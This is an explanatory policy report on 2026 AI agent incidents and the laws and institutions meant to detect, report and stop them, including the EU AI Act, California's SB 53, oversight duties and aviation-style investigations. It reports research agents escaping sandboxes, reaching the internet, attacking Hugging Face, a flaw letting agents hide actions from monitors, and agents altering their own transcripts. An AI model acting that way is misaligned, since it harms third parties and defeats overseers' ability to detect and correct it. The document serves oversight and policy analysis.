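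In September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, despite the company's summer repairs. OpenAI then suspended training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it searched for weaknesses, which led it to cut internet access. Agents in the exercise escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but OpenAI says it found no route that they could trivially use without its monitors detecting them.

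On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's next pause did not follow an incident. In the filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Amodei gave the details on 30 November in a second essay, which Lotz (2026) summarised in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from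 November to January, so that Anthropic could better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and is moving technical staff to safety and security work (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to make later ones more capable.

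Outsiders cannot easily check these steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. It also notes that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The commentary accepts that some delay was real, on the grounds that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

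The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that pausing does no financial harm. Anthropic had warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

### How far to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a given capability level. In his September essay, Amodei argued that work on preventing harm could no longer keep up with advancing capabilities, and that companies should slow down until it could.

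If a developer takes 70 days to find and explain a fault in a model, but builds a new model every 60 days, it will finish each model before it understands what was wrong with the last. If it also uses its models to train their successors, it could pass the fault on to the next model in the meantime.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected several objections to the July letter. Critics said that rules written with the industry's help might protect established companies from new competitors, and that China might not slow down. They also asked why companies needed the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The delays since then show that a company can act alone, at least for some weeks. A longer pause is harder, because a rival that continues could take the lead and make the pause pointless.

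The investor David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That addresses the fear that regulation would destroy the industry, but doesn't establish how long a licence should take when models change every few months.

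Others think the companies are doing far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says even the standard that Anthropic wants rivals to match is woefully inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

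In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

Much of this disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The American companies could slow down without an agreement and keep some of that lead if safety work needed only a few extra months, but if it needs years, as Lifland estimates, they would use up the lead and still not be safe. Neither the estimate of months nor the estimate of years is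 based on a measurement of how long alignment research takes.

The delays documented in 2026 are a more modest test of the 14-day wait. OpenAI took 55 days to recognise the Medicare intrusion, and the earliest of Anthropic's test intrusions went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. A fault that took that long to surface would still be hidden after 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would have been enough for the first case and possibly the second. Anthropic found its intrusions within a day of starting to look, so a developer that searched its records during the wait might need much less time.

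## Laws and institutions that shorten the response

If Congress adopted Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the government would set a pace that companies now set themselves. Existing laws are more modest. Most require developers to keep records, watch for incidents, report them, or make sure that somebody can stop a system. These duties can help people know what a system did, notice a fault, decide how to respond, or act on that decision.

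The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It binds providers, which put AI systems or models on the European market, and deployers, which use the systems in their work. The United States has no comprehensive federal law, but three states have passed their own. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

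### Knowing whose agent it was

During the July attack, Hugging Face could see what the agents were doing on its servers but not who ran them. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which would let a website recognise that it is dealing with an AI agent and could identify the system behind it and the organisation responsible. They also proposed that deployers keep logs of agents' activity, with more detail where the stakes are higher, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

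With an identifier on the agents' requests, Hugging Face could have known whom to contact a week before the two companies made the connection. But an agent that has escaped its sandbox and uses stolen credentials will probably not carry its identifier. Identifiers work better when the operator's network attaches them to all outgoing traffic, because they then do not depend on the agent's cooperation. Identifiers would therefore help more with agents that overload a website than with agents that escape their sandboxes.

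The AI Act does not require identifiers for agents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists ways to identify systems among possible safeguards, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it leaves the choice to the provider. The Code is also voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

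The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Both the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's earliest case were noticed sooner than that, so the evidence would still have existed. The Act does not make the logs public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publication would help other operators recognise similar faults, but the records can contain personal data, passwords and working attack methods.

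### Noticing, and the deadlines that follow

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to a duty to look for faults. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. It sets no frequency for this, and it depends partly on data from deployers. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Since these summaries cover risk assessments, a developer could send them on time without having searched its logs for incidents.

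Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal, run by the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where both developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. Public reports could help when a victim notices a fault before the developer does. However, the law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public.

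Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 puts a looser reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole European market. The Code of Practice adds specific deadlines for its signatories. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets that law's deadlines.

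| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for the first report | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | "without undue delay" | the Act does not specify |
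| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | the signatory learns that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | the developer discovers the incident, or the imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

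Every fixed deadline in the table starts only once the company knows something about the incident. In the Medicare case, recognizing the problem took 55 of the 84 days. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have brought the total to 70 days, and a 72-hour deadline to 58. Even a 24-hour deadline, the strictest, would have left a delay of 56 days, two-thirds of the actual one. The reports also go to the authorities in Europe or the American state concerned, so a separate duty to warn the victim would have been necessary.

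A deadline can shorten detection only if it starts when the event occurs, and none of the rules in the table sets such a deadline. Suppose a developer had to screen the record of every run within seven days and report any incident within 15 days of recognising it. The Medicare case would then have reached the authorities within 22 days, provided that the screening identified it as a fault.

Deadlines that start when a fault is discovered can give a company a reason not to look for faults. The RAISE Act's wording also leaves room for delay, because a company can take a long time to determine whether something counts as an incident. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a related problem in Europe, where the reporting duty depends on a causal link between the AI and the harm. With agents, the harm may come from a combination of the model, an outside tool and the deployer's settings, and different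 companies may hold the relevant records.

### Incidents that the rules miss

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a research model that OpenAI had never released. The Next Web argued that Article 55 may therefore not apply to most of the incident, because it imposes duties only once a model is on the market.

The text of the AI Act largely supports this reading. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release. Providers must still notify the EU's AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. The office can therefore learn early that a powerful model exists, but the notice does not cover what the model later does in tests.

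Article 55 might still have applied to part of the attack. The remaining agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, it may have had to report the model's role. The European Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model. If the research model came from the same run as a released one, the Commission could argue that Article 55 covered both.

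SB 53 does not have this gap, because it covers models that a developer uses only internally. It missed the attack for a different reason. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, as Mission Local reported. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

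- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

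Nobody died in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last of these could plausibly apply. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, and METR's later report showed that agents had altered some of their own records. An official could perhaps have classified altering the records as an incident, but Snow spoke 16 days before METR published the report.

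Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The penalties may be too small to make companies comply. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. OpenAI spends about that much in two days on searching its old records.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposes mandatory monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well. Mandatory monitoring would also address detection, which a reporting deadline does not.

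The first major state lawsuit over the attack uses older law that could apply to any company. On 16 November 2026, 128 days after the first break-in, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. A suit like this may deter later negligence, but it comes too late to help contain the incident that led to it.

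### Who is in a position to decide

Once someone notices a fault, a person with enough knowledge and authority has to decide what to do. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

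These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery. Articles 72 and 73 are in effect delayed too, because they apply only to high-risk systems, so there is no evidence yet of how well any of these provisions work.

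Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes software usually isn't. It can be hard to tell whether a use is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which experts could not clearly classify.

The Act also requires less of deployers than of providers. A provider must design the means of oversight or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A deployer must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to its instructions, and suspend it if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer has no clear duty to carry out the measures the provider specifies. A provider could therefore supply an effective stop button to a company where nobody monitors the system.

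Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some systems include a human only to tick a box, with no intention that the person's judgement should change the outcome. They argue that a company should have to explain how its arrangement achieves effective control, because the presence of a human does not show that it does. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands, which suggests that a human can be present yet provide little control.

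A nominal reviewer can also end up with the blame. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls this person a "liability sponge". His main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show, and Htin argues that her distraction was a predictable result of asking someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours.

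His remedy is to define more precisely what deployers and developers owe. He starts from a formula that American courts use in negligence cases, under which a party is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a hospital could train its reviewers to recognise an AI system's typical errors for $40,000 a year, and the training would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. P · L is then $100,000, so the hospital would be negligent if it skipped the training, even if it employed a reviewer. Htin would also presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm, unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard.

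But nobody knows P for most agents. Htin hopes that mandatory incident reports will supply it, but if the reporting thresholds are as high as California's, the reports will reveal very little about it. His presumption could also encourage developers to produce paperwork that satisfies a standard without making the system safer.

Htin's claim that present laws require a human's presence but not the capacity to oversee is somewhat too strong for the AI Act. Article 14 mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and the Act requires reviewers to have training and authority. The Act is weaker on how deployers must use these reviewers, such as how many cases each may handle or how much time each case gets.

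Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer and examine its models and safeguards as the work goes on, could help with decisions that the company's own staff find hard to make. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in his September essay. An embedded evaluator might have objected on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research indicates that outsiders can find faults that a company has missed. But a company may overrule an evaluator who can only advise in order to keep a release on schedule, and it can dismiss evaluators it invited voluntarily.

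A legal duty to accept audits would make this harder. California has twice come close to creating one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 also required annual audits, with a delay so that enough auditors could enter the field. Under the enacted law, large developers only have to describe how they use third parties.

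On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed an accord at the White House with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It also provides for outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Companies could adopt it at once, whereas the EU's rules for high-risk systems have taken years. But a signatory that falls behind a rival can stop complying without penalty, and it is too early to tell whether the accord has changed what the companies do.

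### Powers to stop a system

When a company can't or won't stop a system, a public authority may have to. Under the AI Act, national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and the Commission can require the same of general-purpose model providers. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

Divided responsibility may slow enforcement. National authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, but the EU's AI Office takes over when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. The office still depends on national authorities for coercive measures, such as entering a company's premises. When an agent combines one company's model with another's software and a third's tools, the authorities could be unsure which of them should act.

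Even with a clear division of work, an official order is slow compared with an agent's actions. After a report under Article 73, national authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. If the provider also took its full 15 days to report, 22 days could pass between the provider learning of the incident and the authorities acting, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days. These powers are useful against a faulty product that stays in use for months. For faster faults, the response has to be decided in advance, as it is with circuit breakers.

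SB 53 gives California no general power to order a developer to shut a model down, and it does not require developers to be able to do so. After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The order calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. On 18 November the state published recommendations for legislation, including continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature adopts them.

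Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that duties to stop and roll back systems suit agents. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody specified those events beforehand, and agents encounter situations nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

The first doubt applies mainly to automatic switches triggered by particular behaviour. It does not apply to limits on total spending or outgoing connections, and a person with a stop button can respond to something entirely new, though more slowly. The second doubt is harder to answer, because no legal duty can undo an irreversible action. For such actions, a law requiring approval beforehand would be more useful.

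### What aviation's investigators can do

After an aircraft accident, an independent body investigates under rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, to prevent further accidents and not to assign blame. A preliminary report is due within 30 days of the accident, whereas deadlines for AI do not run from the event itself. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can examine wreckage and demand records, and courts may not use its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

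METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents with AI agents, or at least review them in depth. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves, to see whether the behaviour returns in similar situations. They would also search the training data for earlier examples and, ideally, retrain models without parts of the data to find out which parts caused the problem.

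This is much more than METR and Redwood got after the July attack, when OpenAI limited the period and the questions they could study. An accident board would not need an airline's consent to ask when the airline first knew of a fault.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in other ways. An airliner crash is obvious, but the hardest part of the Medicare case was finding out that anything had happened. Aircraft carry standard recorders that the crew can't rewrite, while OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts. Regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, but the AI Act lets most providers assess their own systems.

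METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, by which time newer models may be in use. It therefore suggests starting with narrower inquiries that establish the basic facts quickly.

A good investigation also doesn't guarantee a good decision. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A month later, investigators published a preliminary report pointing to an automatic system that pushed the nose down. The model stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after this second crash, within days of it.

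### Does reporting discourage candour?

A company that reports an incident gives prosecutors and rivals information they can use against it. OpenAI published its account of the July attack in August, received a subpoena in September, and was sued in November. California might have sued anyway, and the attorney general's office complains that the company has left detailed questions unanswered. But another developer could conclude from this case that it is safer to write less down.

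To learn from mistakes, American aviation limits the punishment for people who report them. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. If they file within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation, though not for a crime or an accident. The system has collected more than two million reports.

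SB 53 offers a weaker form of this protection. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so they can file before they are certain. The state will publish only anonymous, aggregated summaries, yearly from January 2027. But the law gives developers no immunity for reporting, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of reporting remain unclear.

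Confidentiality can also delay warnings to other companies. If a developer reports a fault in February and the state summarises it the following January, other companies that run the same model may not learn of it for eleven months, and even then the summary may not name the model. A regulator could shorten this delay by sending operators a prompt technical warning while keeping the reporting company's internal account confidential.

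### Rules that come too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects all these laws. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before agents built on language models were widely used, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models only late in the negotiations. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will start more than six years after the proposal. They were most recently postponed partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

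Eight members of Congress called the risks addressed by California's SB 1047 hypothetical before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, now says it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. This is plausible, because developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, beyond a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But nobody can know how officials would have applied the definition, and the bill's audits might not have examined an internal hacking test.

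*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it, so that later rules can be based on evidence. The report concedes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. For the July attack, the reporting rule produced no mandatory report, and the state relied on what OpenAI chose to publish.

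Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. SB 53 partly follows this advice by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not the definition of "critical safety incident" that kept the Hugging Face attack out of the reporting system.
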